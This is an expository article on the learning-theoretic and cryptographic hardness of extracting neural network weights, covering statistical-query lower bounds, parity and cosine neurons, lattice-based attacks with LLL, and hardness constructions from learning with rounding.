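# Is it cryptographically hard to extract a neural network's weights when statistical-query lower bounds do not apply?

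## Background: extraction, statistical queries and cryptographic hardness

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can query it but cannot see its internals. A company that trains a neural network often keeps the weights, the numbers adjusted during training, on its own servers, while customers send inputs and read outputs. An attacker who works out the weights from those exchanges gets the model without paying to train it. The attacker can also use the copy to look for inputs that fool the original, or for signs that a particular record was in the training data. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts attackers by these two motives, theft and reconnaissance.

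Extracting a neural network's weights resembles recovering the secret key of a block cipher, a public procedure that scrambles data under that key. In both cases, an analyst feeds in inputs and tries to work out the secret from the outputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) make this comparison in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call extraction "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise". But ciphers resist analysts because people design them to, whereas people train neural networks to be accurate. If weights are nonetheless hard to recover, the reason has to come from learning theory, which has two main ways of proving that functions are hard to learn: statistical-query lower bounds and reductions from cryptography.

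### ReLU networks and their symmetries

A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which acts on each coordinate separately. With one hidden layer of k neurons it computes

F(x) = W₁ ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁,

where x is a vector of d numbers, W₀ is a k × d matrix of incoming weights, W₁ is a row of k outgoing weights, and b₀ and b₁ are biases. A second hidden layer repeats the step:

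F(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂.

Each neuron is zero on one side of a boundary and affine on the other. These boundaries divide the input space into regions. F is affine on each region, and its slope changes at the critical points, which lie on the boundaries between regions.

Even unlimited queries leave some ambiguity about the weights. Take a network with two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 max(0, x₁ + 3x₂) − 5 max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1).

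Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 leaves the network's output unchanged. The new term, ½ max(0, 4x₁ + 12x₂), equals the old one, 2 max(0, x₁ + 3x₂), because max(0, ct) = c max(0, t) whenever c is positive. Swapping the order of the two neurons doesn't change the output either. An attacker can therefore recover the weights only up to permutation and positive rescaling, at best. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a network may also contain dead neurons, which never affect the output. And since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, several pairs of neurons with opposite incoming weights can sometimes have their weights changed together without affecting the output.

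### What counts as a copy

For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues treat exact extraction, the recovery of the same weights, as a straw man. The hardest goal that makes sense is functionally equivalent extraction, which requires a copy g with g(x) = f(x) for every input x. In fidelity extraction, the goal is for g to agree with f as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution. For classifiers, they measure agreement by the predicted class. In task accuracy extraction, the goal is for g to give the correct answer as often as possible, whether or not f does. The last two goals conflict on inputs where f is wrong, because a faithful copy repeats f's mistakes.

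Extracting a functionally equivalent copy is infeasible in the worst case, even without cryptographic assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks of width 3k whose output is non-zero on at most a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. Finding one of those inputs takes on the order of pᵏ queries. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so k = 10 already means 2⁸⁰ queries. But this hardness result is rather weak, because a copy that returned zero everywhere would have nearly perfect fidelity on uniformly random inputs. A more interesting hardness proof has to rule out approximate copies as well. Learning theorists therefore ask for a function g that approximates the network f with small squared error, the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over a fixed distribution. This is a fidelity goal for numerical outputs. A functionally equivalent copy has zero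 error on every distribution, so if the approximate goal is infeasible, the exact one is too.

### Kinds of access

How hard any of this is depends on what the attacker can ask. Four kinds of access recur in the literature.

| Access | Who picks the input | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical query | Nobody; the answer is an average over a fixed distribution | A mean, correct to within a tolerance |
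| Random example | The distribution | The exact output at that input |
| Hard-label query | The attacker | The predicted class |
| Value query | The attacker | The numerical output |

Random examples are at least as powerful as statistical queries, because an attacker with enough examples can compute the averages that those queries return. Value queries are at least as powerful as random examples if the attacker can sample from the distribution, which is easy for Gaussian noise but harder for a hospital's X-rays. Value queries are also at least as powerful as hard-label queries, because the largest score determines the label. Hard-label queries and random examples have no fixed ranking. A hard-label attacker chooses the inputs but sees only labels, while a random example of a numerical function includes its value at an input the attacker did not choose. Commercial services vary in how much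 they return. Jagielski and colleagues list interfaces that return a label, a label with its confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, all the scores, or the logits, the network's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities.

Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number an attacker needs. Ozer and Yun (2026), in *Privacy*, lecture notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, give the example of a line through the centre of a circle that separates two classes of points. Locating the line to within an angle ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labelled points, because some must fall close to the line. An attacker who chooses the points needs only about log(1/ε), using binary search. For a precision of one in a million, that is roughly twenty queries instead of a million random examples.

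Their other example is closer to cryptography. A secret string s has n bits, and each query a returns the inner product of a and s modulo 2, with a small chance of error. When the queries are random, the best algorithm they cite takes time about 2^(n/log n). The problem is easy if the attacker can choose the queries. The attacker queries some a, then a with its i-th bit flipped. Barring errors, the answers differ exactly when the i-th bit of s is 1. Repeating this and taking the majority result corrects for the errors, so the attacker can recover the whole secret with about n queries, up to logarithmic factors.

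### The statistical query model

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s as a way of designing learning algorithms that tolerate mislabelled data. In the version that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, use, the learner never sees an example. It submits a function φ of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ > 0. An oracle then returns some number v satisfying

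|v − E[φ(x, f(x))]| ≤ τ,

where the expectation is over inputs x from a fixed distribution. Any v within the tolerance is legitimate, including the least helpful one. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, with tolerances no smaller than one over a polynomial.

The restriction sounds severe, but a great deal of machine learning fits inside it. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, each step moves the weights θ by

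θ ← θ − (η/|B|) Σ ∇L(x, f(x)),

where L is the loss at the current weights, η is a step size and the sum runs over a random batch B of examples. Every coordinate of that update is an average of a function of x and f(x), so after rescaling it is an estimate of the answer to a statistical query, with an error of around 1/√|B|. If the batch is large and the training procedure adds random noise that swamps the tolerance, then swapping the batch average for any answer the oracle might have given barely alters the run. An SQ lower bound then applies to the training procedure as well. With a batch of one example and exact arithmetic the argument breaks down, because the update depends on the details of a single point. Jagielski and colleagues list stochastic gradient descent as an SQ method without this qualification, which is fair as a description of typical practice and too strong as a theorem.

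Lower bounds in the SQ model can be proved without relying on an unproven conjecture. Suppose a class contains a vast number of functions with values ±1, nearly uncorrelated with one another. Any one query then has almost the same true answer for almost all of them. The oracle can return that common answer every time, so each query eliminates only a few candidates, and the learner needs a vast number of queries to find the right one. Servedio (2025), in the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts the ability to prove such unconditional bounds as one of the model's chief attractions. However, the argument applies only to SQ algorithms. The textbook example of this limitation is parity, the sum modulo 2 of a hidden subset of the input bits, which no efficient SQ algorithm can learn but which can be learned from ordinary examples with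 elementary algebra.

### Hardness from cryptography

A cryptographic lower bound covers every efficient algorithm, whatever its method, but it depends on the assumption that some problem is infeasible. The proof is a reduction, which shows that an efficient learner could be used to solve that problem. Suppose cryptographers believe it is infeasible to tell whether the labels y in pairs (x, y) come from a function with a secret key or from fair coin flips. Suppose also that an efficient algorithm can learn a class of networks that includes a network for every key. An attacker could run the algorithm on some of the pairs and test its output, a function g, on fresh ones. The function g would predict the labels well if a keyed function produced them, but no better than chance if they were coin flips. The attacker could therefore tell the two cases apart, so if the assumption is true, no such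 algorithm exists.

At present, any proof that a learning problem is hard for every efficient algorithm must rest on an unproven assumption. Servedio explains that if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, a learner could efficiently find a small circuit that fitted its examples, and all reasonable classes of functions would be learnable. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Assumptions can also turn out to be wrong. Servedio recounts that Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived a series of hardness results in 2014 from a conjecture about random constraint problems, which Allen and colleagues soon refuted. Daniely, alone and with co-authors, has since re-derived several of the results from more standard assumptions.

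For extraction, the type of access matters even more than the choice of assumption. In the argument above, whoever runs the learner must supply the data it requests. If the learner uses random examples, the supplied pairs are enough. If it queries inputs of its choice, the underlying problem must stay hard even when the code-breaker can choose inputs too. Pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design to look random even under chosen queries, have this property on strings of bits. But a ReLU network also accepts every real-valued input in between, and a proof must ensure that those inputs reveal no extra information. A reduction also shows only that some members of the class are hard to learn, not that a typical member is.

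### Deep random networks and the way around the bound

The link between SQ bounds and extraction comes from a result about networks with random weights. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) studied h-layer networks with random Gaussian weights, inputs made of n values ±1, and neurons that output only the sign of their weighted sum. If two vectors have cosine similarity c, a random neuron gives them opposite signs with probability proportional to the angle between them, so their expected similarity one layer up is (2/π) arcsin(c). Starting from 0.9, the similarity falls to 0.71, then 0.51, 0.34 and 0.22, after which each layer multiplies it by about 0.64. After enough layers, even inputs that started out very similar are nearly orthogonal.

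A function that scatters its inputs like this has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance, so statistical queries reveal almost nothing about it. Das and colleagues conclude that an SQ learner with reasonable tolerances needs a number of queries exponential in h to predict the output appreciably better than a coin flip. Once the depth grows faster than log n, no efficient SQ learner can do this. Their experimental results are consistent with this conclusion. They trained student networks on 10 million labelled examples from random teacher networks of 2 to 20 layers, with each student sharing its teacher's architecture. Performance on new inputs was close to perfect for shallow teachers and fell to chance for deep ones, whether the networks used sign, ReLU or sigmoid neurons.

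The theorem covers only sign neurons. Das and colleagues left the ReLU case as a conjecture, and Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, later proved a version for a broad family of activations that includes a shifted and rescaled ReLU. In their version, the network rescales every layer's output to unit length, the learner's target is the sign of the final output, and the bound holds with constant probability over the random weights. Chen and colleagues class both results as bounds on correlational queries, in which φ is the label multiplied by some function of the input. Correlational queries are as powerful as general ones for ±1 labels, but general queries are strictly more powerful for numerical outputs, so neither theorem covers a learner who sees the network's actual output values.

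Das and colleagues also asked whether deep random networks might be cryptographically hard to learn, but left the question open. As evidence for hardness, they showed that the outputs on any n^(1/4) distinct inputs, no two of them exact opposites, are close to independent coin flips. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a random polynomial of degree k − 1 over a finite field also has perfectly independent values at any k points, yet anyone who knows k of them can interpolate the rest. An efficient attacker can also make far more than n^(1/4) queries.

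Jagielski and colleagues brought the theorem into the study of extraction. Most attacks at the time used the victim to label a set of inputs and trained a copy on the labels by gradient descent, so the theorem's exponential lower bound applied to them on deep random networks. They concluded that an attacker who wants high fidelity from few queries must either assume something about the victim that distinguishes it from a deep random network or stop relying on statistical queries. Their own attack on networks with one hidden layer searches along lines in input space for critical points and compares the slopes on either side. They note that it "is not an SQ algorithm", because no average over a distribution contains that information.

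The SQ bound therefore does not rule out every extraction attack, and practical attackers exploited this almost immediately. Whether cryptography can rule out the remaining attacks is a separate question. The theoretical part is whether, under a credible assumption, there are ReLU networks that no efficient attacker can copy, even approximately, by choosing inputs and reading exact outputs. If such networks exist, the empirical part is whether the networks people actually train have anything in common with them.

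## Parity and the cosine neuron: hard for statistical queries, easy for algebra

Parity is the textbook example of a function that is hard for SQ learners but easy to learn with elementary algebra. It adds up a hidden subset of the input bits modulo 2. If a secret string s of d bits marks the subset, the output on input x is s·x modulo 2, so there are 2^d such functions. Any two secrets differ in some position, and flipping the input bit there changes one function's output but not the other's. The two functions therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them uncorrelated when inputs are uniformly random.

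This lets us calculate the SQ lower bound. A learner can ask how strongly the unknown parity, with its outputs written as ±1, correlates with some function h of the input. The parities are orthogonal functions of length 1, so the squares of their correlations with h sum to at most 1, much as the squared coordinates of a vector sum to its squared length. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with h larger than the tolerance τ. If the oracle always answers 0, each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, so the learner needs about 2^d τ² queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 10²⁴ queries.

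*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this argument as the intuition behind a theorem that Avrim Blum and five co-authors proved in 1994. The argument covers only correlational queries, but that is enough for ±1 labels. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) shows how to answer any query using two correlational queries and two that do not involve the unknown function.

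### Solving a parity by hand

Individual examples make the problem easy, because each one is a linear equation in the bits of s. Take a four-bit secret and four random examples:

| Input | Output | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |

Adding the equations for 1100 and 1110 gives s₃ = 1. The equation for 0110 then gives s₂ = 0, the one for 1100 gives s₁ = 1, and the one for 0111 gives s₄ = 1, so the secret is 1011. Gaussian elimination recovers a secret of any length d in the same way, in about d³ steps. For a 100-bit secret, 110 random examples reduce the chance of an ambiguous answer to less than one in a thousand, and the elimination takes around a million bit operations.

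An attacker with value queries doesn't need the elimination. Querying the unit vectors 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 returns 1, 0, 1 and 1, which are the bits of the secret.

Random errors in the labels spoil the elimination, because it adds many labels together. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculate that if a quarter of the labels are wrong, a sum of m labels is correct with probability only 1/2 + (1/2)^(m+1). For 20 labels that beats a coin flip by about one in two million. Reyzin reports a wide belief that no efficient algorithm learns noisy parities from random examples, and cryptographers have proposed public-key schemes based on variants of the problem. (Chosen queries get round the noise, as the earlier example from Ozer and Yun showed.)

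Some SQ-hard functions can be learned efficiently even from noisy examples. Blum and colleagues showed this with an artificial class, the parities that depend only on the first log d · log log d bits. Their algorithm collects far more examples than Gaussian elimination needs, which lets it write each unit vector as a sum of only a few of them, so that less noise builds up. On this class it runs in time polynomial in d even with noise, while an SQ learner needs more than polynomially many queries. For parities in general, the algorithm is too slow to count as efficient.

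### The same weakness inside a network

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute a parity on bits by adding up the relevant bits and applying a zigzag function that is 1 at odd numbers and 0 at even ones. Chen and colleagues convert these networks into networks with two hidden layers that accept real-valued inputs, and use them to prove an SQ lower bound. Any SQ learner that achieves a small enough inverse-polynomial squared error on Gaussian inputs needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. No earlier bound of this kind, at any depth, covered both general queries and noise-free outputs.

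Chen and colleagues call the parity version of their bound "somewhat unconvincing". On a non-negligible fraction of inputs, the network's output is the parity of the input's sign pattern, multiplied by a known positive factor. A learner can recognise these inputs, discard the rest, divide out the factor and run Gaussian elimination. An attacker with value queries can read off the secret by choosing d such inputs with the sign patterns of the unit vectors. This class of ReLU networks therefore has an unconditional SQ lower bound but almost no protection against extraction. Chen and colleagues also give a second proof, which replaces parity with learning with rounding, a function from lattice cryptography for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm of any kind.

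### The cosine neuron

Parity is a function on bit strings, and one might suspect that the trouble comes from there. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, study a smooth function of real inputs that behaves in much the same way. It is a single neuron with a cosine as its activation:

f(x) = cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩).

The input x is a Gaussian vector of d numbers, w is a secret unit vector, ⟨w, x⟩ is their inner product, and γ is a frequency that grows polynomially with d. On any bounded region, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate f with a number of neurons polynomial in γ.

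Earlier work had shown that this function is hard for gradient-based learners and for SQ learners whose queries vary smoothly with the output. The cosine runs through many periods as x varies, so a guess at w produces a cosine almost uncorrelated with the true one unless the guess is almost exactly right. With d = 100 and γ = 20, a guess that is off by 6 degrees produces a cosine whose average product with the true one is below 10⁻³⁴. A learner that relies on averages therefore can't tell whether its guesses are getting closer to w.

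Song and colleagues nonetheless recover w in polynomial time from d + 1 random examples. Without noise, the method has four steps.

1. **Undo the cosine.** Dividing arccos(f(xᵢ)) by 2π gives a number aᵢ between 0 and ½, the distance from γ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ to the nearest integer. Hence γ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = εᵢaᵢ + Kᵢ, where the sign εᵢ and the integer Kᵢ are unknown.
2. **Cancel the secret.** Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can compute numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with Σ λᵢxᵢ = 0. Taking the inner product with γw gives Σ λᵢ(εᵢaᵢ + Kᵢ) = 0, an equation in which w no longer appears.
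3. **Find the integers.** The learner knows every λᵢaᵢ and every λᵢ. The signs εᵢ and integers Kᵢ are therefore the coefficients of an integer relation among 2d + 2 known real numbers, and the LLL algorithm can look for it.
4. **Solve for w.** With the signs and integers in hand, the equations from step 1 are linear in γw, and d of them determine it. The overall sign remains ambiguous because cos(−t) = cos(t).

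In one dimension the secret is a single number, γw. Suppose it is 2.3 and the inputs are 1 and 1.7. The outputs are cos(2π · 2.3) ≈ −0.309 and cos(2π · 3.91) ≈ 0.844, from which step 1 gives a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.09. Since 1.7 × 1 − 1 × 1.7 = 0, step 2 gives

0.51ε₁ + 1.7K₁ − 0.09ε₂ − K₂ = 0.

The smallest integer solution, up to flipping every sign, is ε₁ = 1, K₁ = 2, ε₂ = −1, K₂ = 4. The secret is then 0.3 + 2 = 2.3.

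With larger d, nobody can find the solution by inspection, so Song and colleagues use LLL, an algorithm that finds a short vector in a lattice. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors. They truncate the known numbers to N bits and build a lattice in which each vector lists a candidate set of coefficients, along with a huge factor times the sum those coefficients produce. A vector can be short only if its coefficients are small and its sum is zero.

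LLL may return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest one, so the proof must rule out false relations with coefficients up to that size that hold to N bits by chance. There are about 2^(cd²) candidate sets of coefficients, for some constant c, and each passes by chance with probability roughly 2^(−N). N must therefore be well above d², and the proof uses N of order d³.

The theorem requires output errors of at most exp(−(d log d)³), which for d = 10 means outputs correct to about 5,300 decimal places, compared with about 16 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. The running time is polynomial but also large. The general bound that Song and colleagues cite for LLL grows as d⁶ times the cube of the number of digits, or roughly d¹⁵ here. Both figures are what the proof guarantees, and LLL often does better in practice, but the attack clearly needs far more precision than a normal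 computation supplies.

The method also works on |⟨w, x⟩|, which equals max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) + max(0, −⟨w, x⟩) and is therefore a ReLU network with two neurons. The learner applies a cosine to the outputs and proceeds as before. Again d + 1 examples are enough, one more than the learner would need to solve for w if the outputs kept their signs.

### A little noise makes it a lattice problem

If each output contains an error of inverse-polynomial size, say 1/d², the cosine neuron becomes hard for every efficient algorithm that learns from random examples, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The proof starts from learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret vector from noisy inner products modulo an integer. In the continuous version, CLWE, an example is a pair

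(x, γ⟨w, x⟩ + ξ mod 1),

where x is Gaussian and ξ is a small Gaussian error. The task is to tell such pairs from ones whose second entry is uniformly random. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that, for γ ≥ 2√d and inverse-polynomial noise, an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice, including the worst ones. Cryptographers widely believe that no such algorithm exists, and the security of lattice-based encryption rests on problems of this kind.

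Multiplying the second entry of a CLWE pair by 2π and taking the cosine gives a slightly noisy example of a cosine neuron. The reduction modulo 1 makes no difference because the cosine repeats, and the error ξ shifts the result by at most 2π|ξ|. If the second entry is uniformly random instead, the same step gives a label that cannot be predicted from x. A learner that predicted noisy cosine neurons even slightly better than the best constant guess could therefore tell the two cases apart, and so solve the lattice problem.

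The noisy examples still contain enough information to find w. Song and colleagues show that an exhaustive search over directions succeeds even with a small constant error in each output. The search needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but it takes exponential time. Neither the hardness result nor the LLL algorithm covers errors that are smaller than inverse-polynomial but larger than LLL tolerates. Song and colleagues conjecture that the problem remains hard for errors of size exp(−d^c) with 0 < c < 1, since an efficient algorithm would probably mean a breakthrough on lattice problems.

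This hardness does not carry over to value queries. An attacker who moves a distance t along the i-th coordinate axis sees cos(2πγwᵢt), a wave whose frequency gives the size of wᵢ. Querying along the diagonal between two axes shows whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Modest noise does little harm, because the attacker can start with small t and increase it to refine the estimate. Querying a parity at the unit vectors recovers it in a similar way.

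### Clustering with d + 1 points

The integer-relation trick also works without a cosine or labels. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) applies it to points in d dimensions that fall into two groups. Each point's coordinate along a secret direction u is exactly +1 or −1, and its coordinates in directions perpendicular to u are Gaussian noise. The task is to find u and sort the points into their groups. The points have the same mean and covariance as pure noise, so neither statistic helps find u. The best earlier efficient algorithms needed about d² points.

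Researchers had some reason to think this was the limit. Algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data fail with fewer than about d² points. Sum-of-squares, a hierarchy of increasingly powerful convex relaxations, fails below about d^1.5. These two families include the best known efficient algorithms for many statistical problems, and theorists often take their failure as evidence that a problem is hard for all efficient algorithms.

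LLL needs d + 1 points, which for d = 1,000 is 1,001 instead of something like a million. Again there are numbers λᵢ with Σ λᵢzᵢ = 0, where the zᵢ are the data points. Taking the inner product with u gives Σ λᵢyᵢ = 0, where yᵢ is the unknown sign (+1 or −1) of point i. LLL finds these signs, and linear equations then give u. No method can do much better, because d − 1 points do not determine u even when the signs are known.

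The algorithm is as sensitive to noise as Gaussian elimination. Zadik and colleagues expect it to fail if the coordinates along u deviate from ±1 by an inverse-polynomial amount, and a noisy version of a closely related problem is hard under the same lattice assumption as the cosine neuron. The original data are also very noisy, but none of the noise lies along u, so one exact equation still holds. The result does not contradict any known SQ bound, because the bounds for problems of this type assume some spread along the secret direction. But it weakens the case for inferring hardness from the failure of a particular family of algorithms when the data obey an exact equation.

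### How much precision matters

The SQ model behaves oddly when outputs are exact real numbers, because a few queries can identify one function in a very large set. *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2018) considers any finite set of functions in which every two disagree on practically all inputs. A single pair (x, f(x)) then identifies f. If the functions are numbered in binary, a query φ(x, y) can return one chosen bit of the number of the function whose value at x is y. The average of φ is exactly 0 or 1, so even a tolerance of 1/3 reveals the bit, and 100 queries are enough to identify a function in a set of 2¹⁰⁰.

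Chen and colleagues reasonably call this a "cheating" algorithm. Evaluating φ could require a search through all 2¹⁰⁰ functions, but SQ lower bounds apply only to the number of queries, not the computation each one requires. The query also depends on y to unlimited precision. Still, the algorithm rules out a general SQ lower bound for many classes of real-valued functions, however hard they are to learn. It is also why the SQ bounds for cosine neurons cover only queries that vary smoothly with the output.

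Vempala and Wilmes consider three ways to rule such queries out. The first requires φ to change gradually with y, the second adds noise to y, and the third allows only correlational queries, which are enough to train a network by gradient descent on the squared error. Under any of these rules, digits far past the decimal point in an output have almost no effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues instead allow every bounded query and change the functions. Two different parities agree on half of all inputs, and the networks built from them also agree on a substantial share of Gaussian inputs. Many candidates therefore fit a single exact output, so the cheating query cannot decode the function from it.

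Precision also determines what gradient descent can do in principle. Suppose it averages gradients over batches of b examples and rounds each average to the nearest multiple of ρ. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that if bρ is small enough, stochastic gradient descent can simulate any algorithm that learns from random examples, including Gaussian elimination. Roughly speaking, this is because one example changes a batch average by about 1/b, and fine enough rounding preserves that change. The paper also proves that if bρ² is large enough, stochastic gradient descent can do no more than an SQ learner.

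Real models have limited precision even when no one rounds their outputs as a defence. A single-precision number has a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is about d^(−2.4) for a network with 1,000 inputs. This error is far too large for the guarantee behind the LLL attack, and closer in size to the inverse-polynomial errors that make the cosine neuron hard. But rounding follows a fixed rule, and the hardness theorem for the cosine neuron assumes errors of a different kind, so the theorem does not settle whether ordinary floating-point outputs would protect w from someone with only random examples. Learning with rounding is the integer version of this question, with deterministic rounding as the only source of error.

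## Networks built from lattice problems: hard to learn from random examples

Learning with rounding (LWR) is a problem about inner products modulo a whole number q. The secret w and each input x are vectors of n integers between 0 and q − 1. The LWR function computes w·x modulo q and rounds it to one of p evenly spaced levels, where p is smaller than q:

f_w(x) = (1/p) · round((p/q) · (w·x mod q)).

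If the rounding gives p, the label wraps around to 0. The problem is to distinguish examples (x, f_w(x)), where x is uniformly random, from examples whose labels are random multiples of 1/p. With q = 23 and p = 4, rounding sorts the remainders into four groups.

| w·x mod 23 | Label × 4 |
|---|---|
| 21, 22, 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 8 | 1 |
| 9 to 14 | 2 |
| 15 to 20 | 3 |

If w = (13, 6) and x = (2, 5), then w·x = 56, which leaves the remainder 10, so the label is 2/4.

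Without the rounding, each example would be a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination would recover w just as it recovers a parity. With rounding, a learner knows only that w·x is one of five or six remainders. Adding equations also adds their uncertainties, and soon the sum could be any remainder.

### A staircase of ReLUs

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the LWR function. Before the reduction modulo q, w·x is an ordinary integer t between 0 and n(q − 1)². The label depends only on t, and its graph is a staircase that repeats every q. Two neurons make one step, because

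max(0, t − k) − max(0, t − k − 1)

is 0 for t ≤ k and 1 for t ≥ k + 1. A network can therefore add up one scaled pair of neurons for each step up or down. Chen and colleagues bound the number of neurons at order q²n, which for n = 100 and q = 101 is about a million. Every neuron has the same incoming weights, namely w, and only the biases and outgoing weights differ.

Writing each entry of x in binary keeps w·x linear in the bits, so an efficient learner for one-hidden-layer networks on uniformly random bits would solve LWR. But most of the theory of learning neural networks assumes Gaussian inputs, and proving hardness for those inputs takes a further construction.

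### Lifting a function from bits to real numbers

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, found a way to do this without adding noise to the labels. Suppose f is hard to learn on random bits and has values between 0 and 1. Given an example (x, f(x)), one can turn x into a vector z by drawing the size of each coordinate at random and making the coordinate positive where x has a 1 and negative where x has a 0. The vector z has exactly the Gaussian distribution, and its signs spell out x. If f(x) were the right label for z, a learner for Gaussian inputs could learn f.

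The obvious target, f(sign(z)), does not work because it jumps wherever a coordinate crosses zero, and ReLU networks are continuous. The lift replaces it with

f_lift(z) = ReLU(f(soft-sign(z)) − bad(z)).

The function soft-sign, applied to each coordinate, is 0 below −δ, 1 above δ, and linear in between, which takes two ReLUs. In the linear part its output is strictly between 0 and 1, and f could take any value on such inputs. The function bad is a penalty for these cases. It adds 1 for each coordinate within δ of zero, 0 for each coordinate more than 2δ away, and an interpolated amount in between. The outer ReLU turns any negative result into 0.

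Take δ = 0.01 and a function on two bits with f(1, 0) = 1.

| z | soft-sign(z) | bad(z) | f_lift(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −1.3) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.015) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.005) | (1, 0.75) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the value f(1, 0.75) makes no difference, provided it is at most 1, because the penalty cancels it. So for every z,

f_lift(z) = ReLU(f(sign(z)) − bad(z)),

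and anyone who knows f(x) can compute the exact label of z without knowing anything else about f. If δ is 1/(100d), where d is the number of coordinates, the penalty is zero on about 98% of Gaussian inputs. A good approximation to f_lift therefore gives good predictions of f.

The lift adds two hidden layers, one for soft-sign and one for the outer ReLU. LWR on bits needs one hidden layer, so the lifted networks have three. If LWR is hard, no efficient learner can achieve even a small constant squared error on them.

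### Saving a layer

Chen and colleagues found a way to do without the outer ReLU. Their version works for functions of the form f(x) = σ(h(x)), where h takes only polynomially many values, all of them integers. LWR qualifies, with h(x) = w·x. Such a function is a sum over the possible values t of h:

f(x) = Σ σ(t) · [h(x) = t],

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if not. The new lift replaces each bracket with a small one-layer network. Its inputs are the penalties s₁, …, s_d of the separate coordinates and the difference u = h(soft-sign(z)) − t. It has to return 0 if u is a non-zero integer, and also if any penalty equals 1.

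The starting point is the function

ψ(s; u) = Σ max(0, u − sᵢ + s̄ᵢ) − max(0, du),

where s̄ᵢ is the average of the penalties other than sᵢ. The differences sᵢ − s̄ᵢ lie between −1 and 1 and add up to zero. If u is 1 or more, every ReLU is active and the total is du − du = 0. If u is −1 or less, every ReLU is inactive. That deals with the non-zero integers.

For the penalties, Chen and colleagues subtract copies of ψ in which some of the sᵢ are fixed. With two coordinates, and leaving out u, the expression

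ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1)

is zero whenever s₁ or s₂ is 1, because the terms cancel in pairs. With d coordinates the same formula has 2^d terms, which is too many. A truncated version with at most d^(2m) ReLUs works as long as no more than m penalties equal 1 at once. Chen and colleagues make the ramps so narrow that the exceptions have negligible probability. They also work directly with integers modulo q, by cutting the real line into q intervals of equal Gaussian probability and putting a ramp at each boundary.

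Since m has to grow slowly with d, the network is slightly larger than polynomial. The remedy is to add inputs that the network ignores, so that the total number of inputs is d′ = d^m and the size is polynomial in d′. This padding determines the final theorem. Set d = n and m = (log n)^c for any constant c > 0. Suppose an algorithm learns two-hidden-layer ReLU networks of size polynomial in d′ from Gaussian examples, to any desired squared error of 1/poly(d′), in time polynomial in d′. Then LWR, with p, q and q/p polynomial in n, has an algorithm that runs in time

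2^Θ((log n)^(1+c)).

Such a running time, called quasipolynomial, is more than polynomial but far below the subexponential time that researchers expect lattice problems to require, so the assumption only has to be modestly stronger. The learner may output any function. The LLL attack on the cosine neuron gives no reason to expect a successful attack here either, since lattice reduction is a standard tool against LWR and has not broken it.

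The theorem is weaker evidence than it may seem that networks are hard to copy. With n = 1,000 and m = 2, the network has a million input coordinates. In the proof, the chance that a given coordinate lands on or beside a ramp is then 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰, and the weights are of order q × 10⁶⁰. The truncated construction also returns exactly 0 when every penalty is 0, so a copy that always returned 0 would be wrong on fewer than one in 10⁵⁶ inputs. The worst-case networks of Jagielski and colleagues had the same defect. Theorists count these quantities as inverse-polynomial because they are fixed powers of d′, but an attacker would be satisfied with far less accuracy. The three-layer networks from the original lift are better evidence that useful copies can be hard to learn.

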